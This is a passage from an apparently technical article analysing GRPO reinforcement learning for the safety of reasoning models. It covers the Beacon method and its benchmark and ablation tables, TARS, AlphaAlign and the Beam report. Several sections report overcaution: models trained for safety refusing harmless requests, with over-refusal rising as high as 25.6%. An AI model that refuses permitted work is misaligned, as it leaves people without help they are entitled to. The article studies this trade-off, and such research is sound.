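If every prompt had the same safe rate, a share that high would require a safe rate of about 8%. Yet on HarmBench, the untrained Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to only 38% of the prompts. At that rate on every prompt, all eight answers would be violations in only about one group in 2,200. The training prompts may have been harder than HarmBench, but differences in violation rate between prompts probably explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues argue that a reasoning model becomes consistent during post-training. Its reasoning varies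 from one sample to the next, but its answers to a given prompt usually either all follow the safety rule or all break it.

### Violations that become more varied

During training, violations on the pilot's difficult prompts stayed frequent and became more varied. Chen and colleagues measured the variety with semantic entropy, which is high when answers differ in meaning and not only in wording. They call the effect unsafe diversification and attribute it to the entropy bonus.

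When every answer in a group is a violation, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus affect training on that prompt. Let p_y be the model's probability of answer y, r_y the reference model's probability, and λ_KL and λ_H the coefficients of the penalty and the bonus.

- Together the two terms equal λ_KL × Σ p_y log r_y − (λ_KL + λ_H) × Σ p_y log p_y.
- Maximizing this while the probabilities sum to 1 gives log p_y = α × log r_y + constant, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H).
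- The best p_y is therefore proportional to r_y raised to the power α.

Any entropy bonus makes α less than 1, which flattens the distribution. The training runs used 1.0 for both coefficients, so α is one half, and the optimal probabilities are the square roots of the reference model's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the reference model gave plain instructions 90% of the time and instructions inside a story 10% of the time, the optimum is 75% and 25%.

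The theorem assumes that the model can reach only unsafe answers. If it can also reach refusals, the same formula makes them more likely. For a model that starts with 90% plain instructions, 9% stories and 1% refusals, the optimum has 7.4% refusals. That would raise the share of groups of eight containing both refusals and violations from about 8% to 46%, and the safety reward could then drive training. So the entropy bonus could make the violations more varied or help the model find a refusal, depending on how easily it can reach one.

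The effect also depends on using the bonus. The original GRPO objective has none, so α equals 1 and the reference distribution is unchanged. Switching off the bonus would directly test whether the violations still become more varied without it, but the published ablations don't vary the bonus.

### How Beacon works

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Beacon, which adds four parts to GRPO.

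- **A filter on answers.** Beacon sorts the eight answers by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then drops the pair with the smallest gap. If the scores are evenly spaced, this removes the two answers with advantages of ±0.22 and keeps those at ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53.
- **Safe references.** For every harmful prompt, Beacon also trains the model to reproduce a stored safe answer, including its reasoning. This is ordinary supervised training added to the GRPO objective.
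- **Rewards by category.** A reward model scores safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts only safety counts. On benign prompts the reward is either the safety score or the average of all three, whichever is lower.
- **An extra KL penalty on benign prompts.** It keeps the model's answers to legitimate requests close to those it gave before safety training.

The category rewards discourage over-refusal. Suppose a refusal of a benign prompt scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If only safety counted, both would get 0.9. Under Beacon's rule, the refusal gets 0.6 and the helpful answer gets 0.87.

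Only the safe references deal directly with groups in which every answer is a violation. The filter can't, because a yes-or-no reward gives all the answers in such a group the same score, so every gap is zero. A reference also specifies which answer should gain probability, which avoids the main weakness of penalizing every violation by a fixed amount.

### Results on safety benchmarks

The runs used eight answers per prompt and 4,500 training steps. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percentages, where lower is better. The first three columns are rates of harmful answers, the fourth is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, and the last is the average of the four, which Chen and colleagues call the safety error.

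| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 | 15.52 |
| NGRPO | 27.08 | 2.56 | 32.30 | 2.40 | 16.09 |
| GDPO | 28.74 | 2.56 | 31.50 | 1.60 | 16.10 |
| MDP-GRPO | 28.57 | 3.83 | 31.35 | 2.40 | 16.54 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 23.24 | 1.89 | 23.24 | 1.60 | 12.49 |
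| ThinkSafe (supervised) | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 4.50 |
| Beacon | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.88 |

NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO (a variant developed for instructions with many constraints) finished 0.6 to 1 point behind plain GRPO, a gap too small to show that they are worse. NGRPO makes every answer in an all-violation group less likely without showing the model a refusal, so its lack of improvement fits the earlier analysis. The comparison does not include DAPO's filter or Dr. GRPO.

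Plain GRPO's results varied a lot between models. The next table gives the average safety error for two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Before | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
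| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

GRPO helped the DeepSeek models much more and beat ThinkSafe on both, although another supervised method, STAR-1, reached a lower error on the 8B model (13.59). Before training, these models gave harmful answers to roughly half the prompts on all three harm benchmarks. If their safe rates on individual prompts were also near one half, most groups would have contained both safe and harmful answers. That would explain the difference, though the tables don't show how many groups were mixed. GRPO also raised the 8B DeepSeek model's over-refusal rate from 0.40% to 25.60%.

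GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average rate of harmful answers because the rate on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, rose from 8.31% (26 prompts) to 31.95% (100 prompts). The rate fell by about 6 percentage points on HarmBench and about 9 on WildJailbreak.

### How much of Beacon's gain comes from fixing uniform groups?

On Qwen3-8B, Beacon's safety error was 1.88, compared with 15.52 for GRPO. Beacon's changes to GRPO don't account for that whole gap, because its safe references come from the ThinkSafe data, and supervised training with ThinkSafe alone reached 4.50. The drop from 4.50 to 1.88 is a fairer estimate of what Beacon adds.

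The difference between Beacon and ThinkSafe seems to be real. GPT-6 and human annotators gave nearly the same scores as the automatic judge. Beacon scored between 1.9 and 2.1, and ThinkSafe between 4.5 and 5.3. In a test with four kinds of adversarial attack on 300 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 1.33% of the time against Beacon, about 6.6% against ThinkSafe and about 11.8% against GRPO. But the tables don't show how much the results vary across training runs, and all of these results come from one study.

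It is less clear which part of Beacon produces the gain. Chen and colleagues removed parts of it in an ablation on Qwen3-8B. The last column is the percentage of safe answers to harmful prompts.

| Parts used | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5.16 | 10.20 | 24.34 |
| Filter, references | 2.36 | 14.40 | 49.74 |
| Filter, category rewards, benign KL | 4.68 | 1.60 | 50.38 |
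| References, category rewards, benign KL | 5.42 | 1.40 | 50.46 |
| Filter, references, benign KL | 2.04 | 7.80 | 50.32 |
| Filter, references, category rewards | 2.25 | 6.60 | 50.34 |
| All four | 1.88 | 1.20 | 50.64 |

Adding the references to the filter cut the safety error from 5.16 to 2.36, but over-refusal rose from 10.20% to 14.40%. The category rewards and the benign KL penalty together reduced over-refusal to 1.20%.

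The filter's result is hard to explain. The filter alone gives an error of 5.16, about a third of GRPO's 15.52, although it only drops the two answers in each group that contribute least and adds no safe answer to an all-violation group. Removing the filter from the full method also raises the error more than removing the references does (5.42 against 4.68). If uniform groups were the main problem, the references should matter most. Perhaps the GRPO baseline and the filter-only run differed in some other way, such as the reward.

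The error column also seems inconsistent. For the full method, 1.88 is the average of the four benchmarks, including over-refusal. In the run with the filter and the references, over-refusal of 14.40% would by itself bring that average to at least 3.60, but the table gives 2.36. At least some rows must be calculated differently, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues also report that the share of training groups that collapsed generally fell as they added Beacon's parts. They count a group as collapsed if all its answers are violations and no advantage exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. That definition is hard to reconcile with their main runs, which used graded scores and divided by the group's standard deviation. Unless the scores are almost exactly tied, the squares of a group's eight standardized advantages add up to eight, so at least one advantage must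 have an absolute value of 1 or more.

Graded scores seldom give all eight answers in a group the same reward. One exception is when all eight have the wrong format, because Beacon then sets every reward to 0. The measurement may therefore have counted formatting failures, or it may have used yes-or-no rewards like those in the pilot. Either way, it is weak evidence that Beacon works by preventing collapse.

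### Making sure both kinds of answer appear

Supervised training before GRPO can put the missing behaviour into the samples. TARS, the training method Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, starts this way. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful prompts, using a low learning rate and only three passes through the data so that the model's answers stayed varied.

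A heavier version, with six passes and a learning rate about three times as high, gave a worse balance between safety and needless refusals after GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to reduced exploration, especially on harmless prompts. A related possible explanation is that a model whose answers vary less should produce more uniform groups, but the study doesn't count them.

The next experiments used GRPO with groups of eight. In early runs that used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers got shorter. The model stopped reasoning and began refusing harmless requests too.

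The reward contributed to the model's shift to short refusals. A moderation system gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 1 in several categories, and any answer whose highest score was below 0.1 got a reward of exactly 1, so a one-line refusal got the same reward as a reasoned one. Once all eight answers in a group were safe, their rewards were equal and the reward term gave no gradient. Nothing in the training data could then teach the model to reason again or to help with harmless requests. GRPO's division by answer length may also have favoured short refusals while groups still contained both safe and unsafe answers.

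Kim and colleagues solved the problem of tied scores by mixing in harmless prompts, including some that merely sound harmful, and scoring the answers to them for helpfulness. These scores are graded, so even answers of similar quality rarely tie. They compared mixtures with 10% to 90% harmful prompts. A higher share of harmful prompts made the model safer, but also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning.

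With the same prompts, TARS gave a better balance than supervised training or DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the half-harmful mixture, properly formatted answers from TARS resisted 94% of PAIR attacks, in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works, compared with 73% for supervised training. In the Beacon comparison, however, ThinkSafe's supervised training beat GRPO on both Qwen3 models. The results may differ because the light supervised start gave TARS enough safe answers to learn from.

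In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also began with supervised training. Their model can look up a document of safety rules before it answers. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results at each stage, averaged over five safety benchmarks and five over-refusal benchmarks.

| Stage | Safe answers | Over-refusal |
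|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.66% | 6.04% |
| After supervised training | 95.98% | 16.33% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.87% | 6.00% |

Supervised training produced most of the safety gain, and reinforcement learning then removed most of the over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, the hardest of the over-refusal tests, needless refusals rose from 20% to 47% after supervised training and fell to 6% after reinforcement learning. A model that refuses about half the time gives GRPO plenty of contrast between sampled answers, provided its answers to individual prompts are similarly mixed, while a model whose answers are already 96% safe gives it much less. Qwen3-Guard both supplied the safety rewards in training and judged the final answers, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge.

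Wang and colleagues also changed the advantages in the reinforcement learning stage. Most sampled answers looked up the rules, and the researchers feared that GRPO would reinforce lookups simply because they were common. They multiplied each standardized advantage by a weight that is larger for the rarer type of answer. If seven of eight answers use the lookup, the basic formula gives those seven a weight of 0.57 each and the other a weight of 4, before any limits apply. The weights have no effect when every answer in a group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

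In *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the prompt makes refusals more common. It tells the model to reason about safety first and gives the wording of a refusal to use if the request is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues expect this to make correct answers more common at the start of training, much like the hints described earlier.

AlphaAlign also trains with PPO, so a learned value model supplies the baseline for the yes-or-no refusal reward. All-violation groups can therefore still get a negative push. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this push adds little on average when the model almost never refuses, so the prompt wording may matter more than the baseline. Only the helpfulness reward for benign prompts is standardized within a group, which means a slightly better answer can receive as large a bonus as a much better one.

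### Safety in a large training run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Reflection trained one expert model for coding and reasoning and another for alignment, then merged them by distillation, training a student model to match the experts' token probabilities.

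Safety tasks made up 5% of the alignment expert's reinforcement learning. They included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge gave a pass or a fail. The model passed a harmful task if it refused or steered the conversation elsewhere, and a harmless task if it answered, so both violations and needless refusals failed.

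Reflection limited uniform groups by dropping safety tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised training and by having its trainer discard groups with saturated rewards. For honesty training, it sampled 16 answers to each factual question, removed questions whose answers all got the same reward, sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward, and drew equally from each band.

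In the honesty training, too, GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce, because after its initial training the model rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer. Reflection first added supervised examples, about two thirds of them admissions of ignorance. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer then earned a reward of 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable. If a model always fulfils a harmful request, supervised examples of refusals could likewise give GRPO some refusals to reinforce.

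Reflection also derived an equation for how common a behaviour becomes under GRPO. If π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), change at a rate of about

2 × κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here κη is a constant for the training set-up, and g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays as common as it was if g is near zero. As in the formula for the true gradient, the factor π(1 − π) slows the change when a behaviour is very rare or very common.

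A related equation predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within groups. Reflection fitted the equation's constant on one run, then compared predicted and actual gains across 318 runs. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. This is good evidence that the spread of rewards within groups limits how much a model can learn from GRPO, though the runs used many kinds of reward, not only safety rewards.

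### When safe behaviour erodes

When other training weakens a model's refusals, GRPO's reward term can't correct this until a sampled group contains a violation, so the model can lose safe behaviour.

The StrongREJECT result on Qwen3-4B looks like such a loss. The model's share of safe answers to these requests fell from 92% to 68% after GRPO training that was meant to improve safety. Many training groups on similar requests probably contained only safe answers from the start. With graded scores, such groups still produce full-sized updates, so the model may have drifted toward whatever small differences raised the reward. But this happened on only one of the four models. The erosion is also not specific to GRPO, since SafeChain, a supervised method, raised harmful answers on the same benchmark even further, to 41%.

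Beam lost more than half of its gain in refusals of harmful requests during distillation. During reinforcement learning, the alignment expert's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%, restoring most of the lost helpfulness. Reflection saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model.

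Uniform groups were probably not the cause, because distillation doesn't use group-relative advantages. The student learned some tasks from the coding and reasoning expert, which had not been trained in the safety environment, and this may have weakened its refusals. A cleaner test of whether refusals erode under GRPO would be to train a safe model only on mathematics and measure its refusals during training.

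Beam's task selection would make erosion harder to notice during training, because it leaves out harmful requests that the model reliably refuses after supervised training. If those refusals later weakened, the company would have to find out from its separate safety evaluations.
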